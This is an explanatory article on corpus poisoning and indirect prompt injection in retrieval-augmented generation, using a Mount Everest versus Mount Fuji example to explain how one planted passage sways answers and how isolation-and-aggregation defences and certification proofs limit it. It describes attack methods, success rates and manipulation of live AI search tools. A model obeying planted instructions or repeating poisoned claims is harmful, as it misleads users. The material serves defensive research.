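# Limiting the influence of a poisoned passage in retrieval-augmented generation: robust aggregation and attention constraints

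## How can one poisoned passage change the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used it to combine parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training and can state without any passage, with an external collection of text, which people can update without retraining the model. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing chat and Perplexity all work this way, as do many company tools that answer from internal documents.

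Attackers can also exploit the external collection. Anyone who can edit a wiki page, post a comment or publish a website can put text where a RAG system may retrieve it, and a single poisoned passage among ten is sometimes enough to replace a correct answer with a false one. Some defences try to keep poisoned text out of the search results, while others assume that some will be retrieved and limit its effect on the answer.

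### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks, "What is the name of the highest mountain?" A component called the retriever converts the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, and compares it with the vectors of all the passages in the collection, possibly millions. It returns the k passages with the highest similarity scores, where k is 10 in this example. Six of the ten passages name Mount Everest as the highest mountain, and three are about mountains but don't answer the question. An attacker wrote the remaining passage, fourth in the list, to falsely claim that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, which makes it a poisoned passage. The other nine are benign, including the three that don't answer the question.

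Six passages that agree give a comfortable margin against one poisoned passage, but retrieval may return far fewer that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found that most questions had fewer than three supporting passages.

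Ordinary RAG now joins everything into one prompt. With ⊕ for placing texts end to end, the last step is:

answer = LLM(instruction ⊕ passage 1 ⊕ passage 2 ⊕ … ⊕ passage 10 ⊕ question)

Nothing in this string marks passage 4 as less trustworthy than the passages around it, and no step counts how many passages agree. Any weighing of evidence happens inside the model.

### Two routes through the model

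A language model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, the hidden state, and revises that vector layer by layer. The revision draws on other tokens through attention. In simplified form, the new content for the token at position i is a weighted sum:

new(i) = a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + … + a(i,i)·v(i)

Here v(j) is the information token j provides, and a(i,j) is the attention weight, which sets how much token i draws on token j. For each token i, the weights are never negative and add up to one. The sum stops at i because models that write text from left to right use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A table called the attention mask specifies which tokens may attend to which. A real model computes many such sums in parallel in every layer, but the simplified sum is enough to show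 how passage 4 can do harm.

A poisoned passage can influence the answer directly. The question comes last in the prompt, so its tokens and the answer's tokens can attend to all ten passages. Because attention weights add up to one, any weight on the tokens for "Mount Fuji" leaves less for the Everest passages. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned passages tend to draw disproportionate attention, usually because they contain phrases that state or strongly imply the attacker's answer. The researchers treat attention weights as a rough proxy for influence, not as a measure of cause.

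The poisoned passage can also affect the answer indirectly, through the other passages. Passages 5 to 10 come after it, so their tokens can attend to it, and the hidden states for a truthful passage about Everest may already carry some of the Fuji claim before the model starts the answer. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) tested for this effect by computing the hidden states of benign passages twice, once under causal attention and once with all attention between passages switched off. They then had the model answer from one benign passage's stored states at a time. The average probability of the first token of the correct answer was 0.049 with the causal states and about 0.06 with the states computed without attention between passages.

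The difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of poison than it appears, because switching off all attention between passages also stops benign passages from interfering with each other. In their tests with one poisoned passage, Dekel and colleagues also place it last by default, next to the question, where no benign passage can attend to it. If this measurement kept that default, the difference must have a cause other than benign passages attending to the poisoned one.

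The position of the poisoned passage somewhat affects the attack's overall success rate. With the model Mistral-7B and five passages, Dekel and colleagues got the attacker's answer on 55% of Natural Questions items when the poisoned passage was last, 49% when it was first and 50% when its position was random.

### What the attacker controls

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, define a threat model that later papers have adopted. The attacker chooses the content and position of up to k' of the k retrieved passages, and may also know the model and its weights, the collection, the user's question and the defence. An attacker who uses knowledge of the defence to design the passage is called adaptive. Assuming that the attacker knows this much is deliberately pessimistic, because many published defences have withstood the attacks their designers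 tried and then failed against stronger ones.

In the usual version of the threat, the attacker adds k' passages but cannot edit the benign ones. The list holds only k passages, so each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked benign passage. With k = 10 and k' = 1, the Fuji passage displaces the tenth benign passage and leaves the top nine unchanged. In a harsher version, the attacker rewrites k' of the original passages, which may be the most useful ones. Most experiments keep k' small. Xiang and colleagues justify this with web search, where an attacker may push one site up the rankings but is unlikely to control all the top results.

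Attackers write two kinds of poisoned passage. The first makes a false claim. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short, plausible passages asserting a wrong answer chosen in advance. The Fuji passage is of this kind, an ordinary document except that it is untrue.

The second family is the planted instruction, known as indirect prompt injection. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described how text that an application is likely to retrieve can carry commands to the model, and argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) bases this distinction on trust, treating the prompt as trusted because the system's designers write it and retrieved documents as untrusted because they come from outside. Its example is a CV that includes an order to rate the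 candidate as the best fit. In the mountain example, the poisoned passage would direct the model to answer "Mount Fuji" without making any claim about the mountain's height.

The two families call for different countermeasures. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to screen passages, it flagged 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the false statements in their own attack. A false sentence doesn't look out of place in an encyclopedia article the way an instruction does, so the surest way to expose it is to compare it with other sources.

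Xiang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an undefended system with one poisoned passage among ten. The figures below are percentages for Llama-2-7B on 100 questions from each of two datasets. One of them, RealtimeQA, contains questions about recent news.

| Input to the model | RealtimeQA: correct | RealtimeQA: attacker's answer | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: attacker's answer |
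|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 2 | – | 10 | – |
| Ten benign passages | 61 | – | 57 | – |
| One of ten has a false statement | 9 | 76 | 33 | 38 |
| One of ten has an instruction | 1 | 97 | 2 | 93 |

The first two rows show that this model answers almost none of the questions correctly without passages, so a designer cannot just drop retrieval. The other two rows show that a small amount of poisoned text is enough to undo the benefit of retrieval.

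These numbers vary between studies. Xiang and colleagues report that Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer on 80% of RealtimeQA questions when one passage in ten was false, while Choudhary and colleagues report 23%. The second team placed the false passage at random, but Dekel and colleagues found that position changes the result by only a few points, so other differences in set-up must matter more. Choudhary and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave the attacker's answer on 27% of questions from RealtimeQA and 5% from Natural Questions.

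Retrieved passages can mislead a model even when it has good parametric knowledge. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions that it answers correctly 92% to 100% of the time unaided. Outdated documents, with no attacker involved, misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions. They misled it much less often in law (12 of 46 questions), code (2 of 18) and policy (2 of 15), though these samples are too small to rank the fields.

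### Whether the passage must first be found

A poisoned passage has to clear two hurdles. The retriever must select it, and the model must then follow it. The chance of a successful attack is therefore roughly a product:

P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, given retrieved)

Zou and colleagues showed that neither matching the question nor swaying the model is enough alone. The search always retrieved texts built only to match the question, but these produced the attacker's answer on just 3% of Natural Questions items. It never retrieved texts optimised only to sway the model.

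Experiments differ in whether the poisoned passage must first be retrieved. In an in-set test, researchers put the passage straight into the retrieved set, so they measure only whether it changes the answer once it is there. In an in-corpus test, they add it to the whole collection, and the retriever may or may not select it. Dekel and colleagues ran both tests with Llama-8B, five passages and no defence. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared on 41% of questions in-set and 32% in-corpus. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more passages, the figures were 68% and 67%. The retrieval step therefore did not reduce the attack's success much when the text was written to match a known question.

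The best-known success rate in this literature is the 97% that Zou and colleagues report on Natural Questions. They planted five texts per question in the corpus of a system that retrieves five passages, so the model usually received almost nothing else. When Zhang and colleagues cut the same attack to one text per question, it succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. A single text of their own design succeeded on 85% to 97%.

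Getting a poisoned passage retrieved is harder outside the laboratory, because an attacker cannot know how users will phrase their questions or which other passages will compete with it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) argues that many injection tests measure what happens after retrieval without checking whether natural queries would retrieve the planted text. A Cornell Tech test, described in Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026), has this limitation because the researchers deliberately altered pages only after a research agent had fetched them, to avoid polluting the web. About 13 planted words then got a fictional product into 38% to 51% of the responses.

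Attempts to plant false claims in live AI search tools have had mixed results. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' other topics mostly weren't picked up. In a piece reposted on SoylentNews, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes how ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, from one false article on a personal website, that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Both later stopped, according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Hardly anyone else had written on that subject, so the article had no competition in the search or in the prompt, whereas the Fuji passage competes with six others.

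The in-set test is the right way to judge a defence that acts after retrieval, because the defence has to act on every question. The test does not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

### Measuring the damage

Four measures recur. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the same share under a particular attack. The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which there is a proof that the answer stays correct whatever the k' poisoned passages contain. A better attack than the one tested may lower robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the stated limits.

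A low attack success rate does not show that a system works. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless. Less extreme cases are common, because a model that avoids the attacker's answer, such as Mount Fuji, may still give another wrong answer, such as K2. Choudhary and colleagues tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice news questions, with one planted instruction and no defence. The attack succeeded on only 2.6% of questions, but the model answered only 26% correctly, compared with 37% without an attack.

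The same gap appears when a defence is in place. With Llama-8B and ten passages on HotpotQA, Dekel and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 66% to 28% by stopping passages from attending to each other. Accuracy rose only from 18% to 26%, so most of the averted attacks became other errors. The share of answers containing neither the attacker's answer nor the right one was therefore at least 46% with the defence, compared with at least 16% without it.

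Scoring also adds noise. Many papers check whether a given string appears in the response, but a response such as "Some sources name Mount Fuji, but the highest mountain is Everest" contains both the correct answer and the attacker's. In one undefended test by Dekel and colleagues, with the reasoning model Qwen3 on trivia questions, accuracy was 80% and attack success was 81%, so at least 61% of the responses must have counted as both. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this overlap by counting a response as correct only if it omits the attacker's answer, but this rule would mark the sensible Everest response as a failure. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking how each one scores responses.

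### Combining passages or constraining attention

Both routes through the model exist because ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one prompt and lets attention operate freely across them. One group of defences instead has the model process each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. A rule then combines the results, a step called aggregation. RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, works this way. In the mountain example, the model would produce six answers of Everest, one of Fuji and three statements that the passage does not help. The poisoned passage cannot affect how the model processes the others, and it contributes only one of the ten answers, however persuasive it is. The rule depends on useful benign passages outnumbering poisoned ones.

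The other group keeps the single prompt and changes the attention. A changed mask can stop passages 5 to 10 from attending to passage 4, which blocks the indirect route, but the answer can still draw directly on the Fuji claim. Other methods address the direct route by using the attention weights to find a passage with outsized influence, then removing it or scaling it down. Changing the mask requires control over the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not normally have, whereas the simplest form of aggregation needs only the model's written answers.

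## How does answering from each passage separately work?

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2024, generates an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Isolating the passages is simple, but it is harder to combine free-text answers without giving the attacker a new way to influence the result. Most of the related methods differ in how they combine the answers.

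### Writing the separate answers

The system first divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbours in the ranking. The number of groups is

m = ⌈k / ω⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the version that Xiang and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop, every passage stood alone, and ω = 1 is still the default in the later, more general version. Each passage belongs to exactly one group, so k' poisoned passages can affect at most k' groups.

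For each group, the model receives the question, that group's passages, and an instruction to use the passages and not its prior knowledge, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages contain nothing relevant. These calls don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

Abstention keeps unhelpful passages out of the result. Three of the ten passages in the mountain example don't name the highest mountain, so a model forced to answer from them would have to guess. It might guess K2 or even the attacker's answer. The system discards the three "I don't know" replies, which leaves n = 7 answers, six for Everest and one for Fuji. The attacker cannot make the model abstain on a truthful passage, because the model processes that passage without the poisoned text.

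### Why a plain vote is not enough

For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. The prompt lists options A to D and a fifth option, "No information found", which serves as the abstention. The model picks one letter for each passage, and the system returns the most frequent letter.

This rule fails on free text because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. "Mount Everest", "Everest is the highest" and "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, are three different strings. If six truthful passages produced six different wordings, two poisoned passages that produced the same wording would win with two votes, against one for each truthful answer.

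Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, measured this effect on an AI assistant that answers questions about company policy from stored memories. An attacker had planted one false memory. The assistant answered each question five times, each time from five memories drawn at random. The false memory led to nearly the same sentence every time, while the other replies, often a form of "I don't know", varied in wording. The attacker won in 14 of 15 scenarios when a program counted identical strings, but in only two when a second model sorted the same replies by meaning. This comparison overstates how well sorting by meaning works, since the attacker won 37.8% of the time under that method over 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat the string count at that scale.

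Part of the remaining weakness comes from the random draws, which overlap. With 11 memories in the pool, each draw of five has a 45% chance of including the false one. With 20 memories, the chance falls to 25%, and the attack succeeded in only 8% of trials. RobustRAG's groups do not overlap, so a single poisoned passage can affect only one of them. Sharma's second model also labels each reply as correct, malicious or neither. This is easy in a test, because each scenario specifies both the right answer and the attacker's. A deployed system has neither answer, so the second model would have to recognise false claims without them.

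Another option is to group answers by similarity before voting. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, converted the isolated answers into vectors, treated two answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.85, and took the majority. With Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, this cut the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten. The poisoned passage reached the top five for only 77% of the questions, so the attack may have succeeded in as many as half the votes that included it. Qian describes no abstention step, and without one, responses based on passages that contain no answer are still counted. Similarity is also a crude test of agreement, because contradictory answers such as "The highest mountain is Everest" and "The highest mountain is Fuji" can differ in only one word.

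### Counting keywords

Xiang and colleagues count words and short phrases instead of whole answers. A language-processing program picks out the informative words in each answer, mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, and reduces them to their dictionary form. It also keeps phrases made of neighbouring informative words. Each word or phrase counts once per answer, so a passage that leads the model to write "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count for "Fuji".

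The system then keeps every keyword whose count is at least

μ = min(α·n, β)

where n is the number of answers that remain after abstention. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. Suppose that four of the truthful passages lead to "Mount Everest", the other two to "Everest is the highest mountain", and the poisoned one to "Mount Fuji". With n = 7, the threshold is min(1.4, 3) = 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers.

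| Keyword | Answers that contain it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Everest | 6 | yes |
| mount | 5 | yes |
| Mount Everest | 4 | yes |
| high | 2 | yes |
| mountain | 2 | yes |
| highest mountain | 2 | yes |
| Fuji | 1 | no |
| Mount Fuji | 1 | no |

Finally, the system sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes the final answer from this list without seeing any passage. The attacker's words can reach this prompt only if they pass the threshold.

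The threshold is weaker than the example suggests. With ten separate passages and α = 0.2, α·n is at most 2, so β has no effect; it matters only above 15 answers. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, α·n is at most 1 and every keyword passes, including "Fuji". The model then receives "Everest" and "Fuji" in one list without their counts, and has to choose between them from parametric knowledge, which covers the highest mountain but not last week's news. Cases with five or fewer answers may be common, given how few supporting passages Zhang and colleagues found for most questions.

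An attacker who knows the rule can also promote a word that a benign answer already contains. If one truthful answer mentions K2 as the second-highest mountain, a poisoned passage that promotes K2 raises the word's count to two, above the threshold of 1.4. Higher values of α and β prevent some of these failures, but they also remove correct keywords that only a few passages support.

### Adding up next-token probabilities

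Keywords can capture a short answer, but they lose too much of a paragraph. For longer text, Xiang and colleagues use a second rule, decoding aggregation, which combines information from the passages while the model is writing. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model does this separately for each passage, and decoding aggregation adds up each token's probabilities across the passages.

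The system starts by dropping each passage for which the model would reply "I don't know" with a probability of 0.99 or more. It then repeats four steps until the answer is complete:

1. For each remaining passage, the model computes next-token probabilities from the instruction, the question, that passage and the answer so far.
2. The system adds the probabilities for each token.
3. It finds the two tokens with the largest sums, p₁ and p₂, and computes the gap p₁ − p₂.
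4. If the gap is larger than a threshold η, it takes the top token. If the gap is at most η, it takes the token that the model predicts from the question and the answer so far, without any passage.

Suppose the answer so far is "Mount" and only passages 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 name Everest. The probabilities below are invented, and each row's remaining probability goes to other tokens.

| Passage | "Everest" | "Fuji" |
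|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 4 (poisoned) | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 5.01 | 1.08 |

The gap is 3.93, so with η = 0 the next token is "Everest". Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one poisoned passage can reduce the gap by at most 1. The six truthful passages alone produce a gap of 4.90, and the worst possible poisoned passage, with 1 for "Fuji" and 0 for "Everest", would reduce it to 3.90. However, if only passage 6 supported "Everest", the next token would be "Fuji", because the attacker's 0.98 is higher than passage 6's 0.75.

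Differences in wording do less harm here than in a vote on strings. The model continues the same partial answer with each passage, so once that answer begins with "Mount", a passage that would have led to "Everest is the highest" also supports "Everest" as the next token.

The fallback in step 4 matters mainly for long text. Short answers use η = 0, so the fallback applies only when two tokens tie exactly. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues tried η = 1 and η = 4. At η = 4, the gap of 3.93 in the table would be too small, and the model would have to complete "Mount" from parametric knowledge. A poisoned passage cannot directly influence that choice, but the model's parametric knowledge may not include the answer. This does little harm in a biography, where grammar and context determine many of the tokens.

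Keyword aggregation needs only the model's written answers, so it works with any commercial service, while decoding aggregation needs the model's next-token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run decoding aggregation on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface would have required a separate call for each token and each passage.

### How many passages to put in a group

Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer and let it connect facts from neighbouring passages. But they also leave fewer answers to combine, and a poisoned passage can corrupt its group's answer even when the other passages in the group are truthful.

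With ω = 3, the ten mountain passages form four groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9, and 10 alone. The Fuji passage is in the same prompt as passages 5 and 6, which both name Everest. If that group answers Fuji, the first group still answers Everest, the third does too because of passage 8, and the fourth abstains. Everest then leads by two to one instead of six to one. With ω = 10, all the passages are in one group, and the method becomes ordinary RAG.

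In tests on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, larger groups of passages generally raised accuracy when there was no attack but lowered the accuracy that Xiang and colleagues could certify. Without an attack, decoding aggregation with single passages was 7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary RAG, but using groups of three removed that loss.

### Results against the attacks of the time

Xiang and colleagues tested both rules on the same two sets of 100 questions they had used for the undefended system, and on 50 requests for a short biography. Google Search supplied the passages, and one in ten was again malicious. They used GPT-4 to generate the false statements, following PoisonedRAG's method. For the two question sets, the attack passage repeated its malicious text ten times.

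The table gives percentages for Mistral-7B with single-passage groups.

| Attack and defence | RealtimeQA: correct | RealtimeQA: attacker's answer | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, no defence | 16 | 80 | 41 | 37 |
| False statement, keywords | 72 | 15 | 64 | 12 |
| False statement, decoding | 56 | 11 | 63 | 7 |
| Instruction, no defence | 5 | 66 | 8 | 85 |
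| Instruction, keywords | 72 | 15 | 62 | 11 |
| Instruction, decoding | 57 | 5 | 65 | 7 |

Both rules prevented most of the attacks. With 100 questions, the difference between 15% and 11% is four questions, too few to rank the two rules on attack success. The difference in accuracy on RealtimeQA is larger. Decoding answered about 15 fewer questions correctly than keywords under attack, and it was also less accurate without an attack (62% against 71%). Results with Llama-2-7B were similar, with the attacker's answer appearing on 9% to 12% of questions with keywords and on 3% to 6% with decoding.

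With keyword aggregation, 15% of attacks on RealtimeQA succeeded, whether the poisoned passage contained a false statement or an instruction, although the undefended model reacted differently to the two. Isolation should produce this similarity because either kind of passage can contribute only one answer. The low threshold for questions with few answers may be one reason some attacks still succeeded.

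With GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA, keyword aggregation cut the attack success rate for false statements from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy under attack was 51.6% with or without the defence. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 56.4%, which offset the gain in robustness.

On biographies, the attack success rate fell to zero in every test, from between 44% and 100% without a defence. The attacker was trying to insert one fixed claim, for example that the person was born on January 11, 1990, so a zero rate does not rule out other damage to the text. As a second measure, GPT-3.5 graded each biography from 0 to 100. When the attack used planted instructions, Mistral-7B's average grade rose from 29 without a defence to about 65 with keywords and 70 with decoding, compared with 78 for ordinary RAG without an attack.

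These results show that the mechanism worked for models released in 2023, against attacks not adapted to RobustRAG. They don't predict the rates for current models or for an adaptive attacker. The method's proofs address only the adaptive attacker.

### Giving some passages more weight

Researchers were adding up token probabilities across documents before anyone used the idea for security. *DynE* (2020) averages next-token probabilities from separately read documents to write a single summary. *RetGen* (2021) combines predictions in a similar way to write text grounded in retrieved documents. *REPLUG* (2023) computes a weighted average, giving more weight to documents that are more similar to the input. RobustRAG does nearly the same thing, but it weights every passage equally and adds abstention and the fallback.

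Equal weights matter for security because weighting by similarity would favor poisoned passages, which must be similar to the query to be retrieved. Xiang and colleagues also ignore search rank and publication date because attackers can manipulate them. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) does use such signals. For large sets of documents, it draws weighted samples and aggregates the results. The better choice depends on how hard it is to fake a high rank in a particular search engine.

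The model's own confidence is another possible weight. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, use entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. If Hⱼ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities for passage j, its weight is

wⱼ = exp(−Hⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−Hᵢ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour confident predictions. The aim is to ignore distracting passages, and the researchers had good reason to distrust similarity for this purpose. In their test, the retriever rated the passage with the answer as more similar to the question than the distractors in only about 57% of cases. Entropy was generally lower for the passage with the answer.

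A confident false answer also has low entropy. Suppose the entropy is 0.5 for each of the six Everest passages, 0.1 for the attacker's Fuji passage, and so high for the other three that their weights are negligible. With τ = 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues used for three of their four models, the Fuji passage receives 90% of the total weight, even though the Everest passages outnumber it six to one.

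The numbers are invented, but there is indirect evidence for the pattern. *When Context Bites* (2026) measured the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the 2Wiki dataset. Poisoned contexts raised the average probability of the tokens the model generated, and ten sampled answers tended to converge on the attacker's target. The evidence is indirect because it comes from whole retrieved contexts, not passages read in isolation.

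Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, move further from equal weights by replacing the sum with a maximum. For each document, their method adjusts the model's raw token scores to favour tokens that the document makes more likely than they would be without any document, then adds a bonus for the document's relevance to the question. The next token is the one with the highest adjusted score from any document.

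Taking the maximum lets a single document decide a token, which is useful when only one document contains a needed fact. The model can take one fact from the first document and the next from another, even though it reads them separately. With Mistral-Nemo on HotpotQA, the method scored up to 66, compared with 64 for a prompt containing all the documents. Corallo and Papotti designed it for speed and for questions of this kind, not for security. Letting one document decide would be a weakness under attack, because the Fuji passage would need only one score higher than those from the six Everest passages, and no number of truthful passages could outvote it.

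### Letting a language model judge the answers

All the rules so far assume that a question has one correct answer, but some questions have several. A search for Michael Jordan's year of birth may return 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. A vote would discard the answer with less support, although both are correct.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such cases called MADAM-RAG. Each document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model that answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents read the aggregator's response and may revise their own answers. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer or, in the main experiments, for at most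 three rounds.

On FaithEval, a test with contradictory documents and one correct answer per question, MADAM-RAG raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 27.3% with all the documents in one prompt to 43.1%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 38.5% to 57.7%. The gain was much smaller on RAMDocs, a dataset by MADAM-RAG's developers that mixes ambiguous questions, false documents and irrelevant ones, where Llama-3.3-70B improved from 32.6% to 34.4%.

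This design gives up some of isolation's protection against poisoning because only the first round is isolated. After that, a false claim can reach every other agent through the summary, and the aggregator reads the attacker's argument directly. Unlike a count of answers, a language model may be swayed by how persuasive an answer is. The single-passage attack by Zhang and colleagues exploits this kind of judgement by stating that many sources are outdated and that the latest data confirm the false answer.

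Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG against that attack, with GPT-5-mini and one poisoned document among ten. Even without an attack, the system gave no answer to 41.4% of the clean questions. Its clean accuracy was 56.6%, compared with about 92% for ordinary RAG with the same model. Some of this may be due to the reimplementation, in which agents read each other's full replies instead of a summary. Korn took that feature from the published code, which differs from the method's description.

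In RobustRAG, the model that writes each isolated answer still reads the raw passage, including any commands in it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) converts the raw text into structured claims before any agent acts on it, which removes the free-form language an attacker could use to steer an agent. This helps less against a plain false statement, because "the highest mountain is Mount Fuji" is still false as a structured claim, and the system still has to weigh it against the claims from other passages.

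## What can be proved about the combined answer?

RobustRAG's tests used only two attacks, neither designed against it. Under those attacks, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly. Its accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 72% and could be far lower, and testing more attacks would not rule that out.

A defence can also look misleadingly strong when it is tested against an attack with a small budget. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports this for models that rank passages or grade answers. Xiang and colleagues cite an older example from image recognition, a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. To avoid this cycle of defences and stronger attacks, Xiang and colleagues designed rules for which they could calculate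 the worst case.

### The worst answer an attacker can cause

Take one question with a known reference answer a, and the k benign passages that the search returns when nobody is attacking. Let M(r, a) be the score of a response r. The defence is τ-robust on this question if

M(r, a) ≥ τ for every response r that any k' injected passages can produce

For short questions, M is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, so τ is also 1 or 0. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of test questions. For biographies, M is a grade from 0 to 100, and τ is the lowest grade an attacker can force.

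Nobody can test every possible poisoned passage, because there are infinitely many. But when passages are isolated, a poisoned passage affects the result only through the model's output for that passage, and the aggregation rule limits how much one output can change the result. When a proof succeeds, the possible attacks can therefore lead to only a finite set of final responses. A program can list and score these responses, and the lowest score is τ.

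The calculation starts from the top k − k' benign passages, because injection pushes out only the lowest-ranked ones. It assumes a poisoned passage can make the model output anything, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion or commands. It requires the model to give the same output each time it receives the same input, which Xiang and colleagues ensure by always taking the most probable token.

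### Votes

The simplest proof is for multiple-choice questions. Among the k − k' remaining benign passages, let A be the number of votes for the leading option and B the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add up to k' votes but cannot remove any. The leader therefore finishes with at least A votes, and every other option with at most B + k'. The leader is sure to win if

A − B > k'

A lead of exactly k' is not enough, because the attacker could force a tie.

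Suppose the mountain question offers Everest, K2, Fuji and Kilimanjaro as options. With one poisoned passage, nine benign passages remain. Six vote for Everest and three abstain, so Everest leads by six votes, and the poisoned passage can add only one vote for another option. With four poisoned passages, three more benign passages are lost, including one that names Everest. Everest still has five votes, while Fuji can have at most four. A fifth poisoned passage would allow a tie, so the guarantee holds for up to four poisoned passages in ten. It holds for that many only because no benign passage votes for a wrong answer.

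Grouping passages weakens the guarantee. An injected passage also moves later passages down the list, which changes their groups, so the calculation has to cover every possible position and take the worst result. Suppose the passages are in groups of three, and any group without poison answers Everest if at least one of its passages does. Wherever the attacker places one poisoned passage, at least two of the other groups vote for Everest, which is enough. But two poisoned passages can corrupt two of the four groups, leaving Everest and the attacker's answer tied at two votes each.

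### Keywords

The keyword rule has no single winner, because it keeps every word or phrase whose count reaches μ = min(α·n, β), with n again the number of answers left after abstention. If c benign answers contain a word, the attacker can leave its count at c or raise it to as much as c + k'. There are three possible outcomes:

- If c ≥ μ, the word always passes.
- If c + k' < μ, the word never passes.
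- Otherwise, the attacker decides whether it passes.

The program lists every combination of the words that the attacker controls, adds the words that always pass to each one, and has the model write a final answer from each list. If the reference answer appears in all the final answers, the question has a certificate. Xiang and colleagues report that the attacker usually controls fewer than ten words, which means at most 512 lists. Biographies produced too many keywords for this approach, so the researchers had the model write short phrases for each passage and kept only those of more than two words.

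The next table shows the outcomes when the model answers from all ten passages. The numbers are counts among the benign answers.

| Setting | Always passes | Attacker decides | Never passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, β = 3, one poisoned (μ = 2) | 2 or more | 1 | 0 |
| α = 0.2, β = 3, two poisoned (μ = 2) | 2 or more | 0 or 1 | none |
| α = 0.5, β = 5, two poisoned (μ = 5) | 5 or more | 3 or 4 | 0 to 2 |

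In the first row, a word that appears only in the poisoned answer has a count of 1 and cannot pass. In the earlier example, one truthful answer mentioned "K2", so the attacker can still decide whether "K2" is on the final list, but cannot add "Fuji".

In the second row, two poisoned passages that both lead to "Fuji" give it a count of 2, which is enough to pass. The attacker could do the same with any other word, so the set of possible keyword lists is no longer finite. The published procedure lists only words from the benign answers, so it would miss "Fuji" and could certify a question that the attacker can corrupt. The proof must therefore also assume that μ is greater than the number of poisoned answers.

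This condition can also fail with a single poisoned passage if many benign passages lead to abstentions. Suppose the model answers from b benign passages and j poisoned ones. A word found only in the poisoned answers has a count of j, and α·n is α(b + j). Provided j is below β, such a word fails to pass only if

b > j(1 − α)/α

With α = 0.2, the system needs more than four benign answers for each poisoned one. With α = 0.5, benign answers only need to outnumber poisoned ones, which is the honest-majority assumption applied to the answers. Xiang and colleagues use α = 0.2 by default for short questions. It is unclear whether their certified scores include questions with four or fewer benign answers, for which the published proof has this gap.

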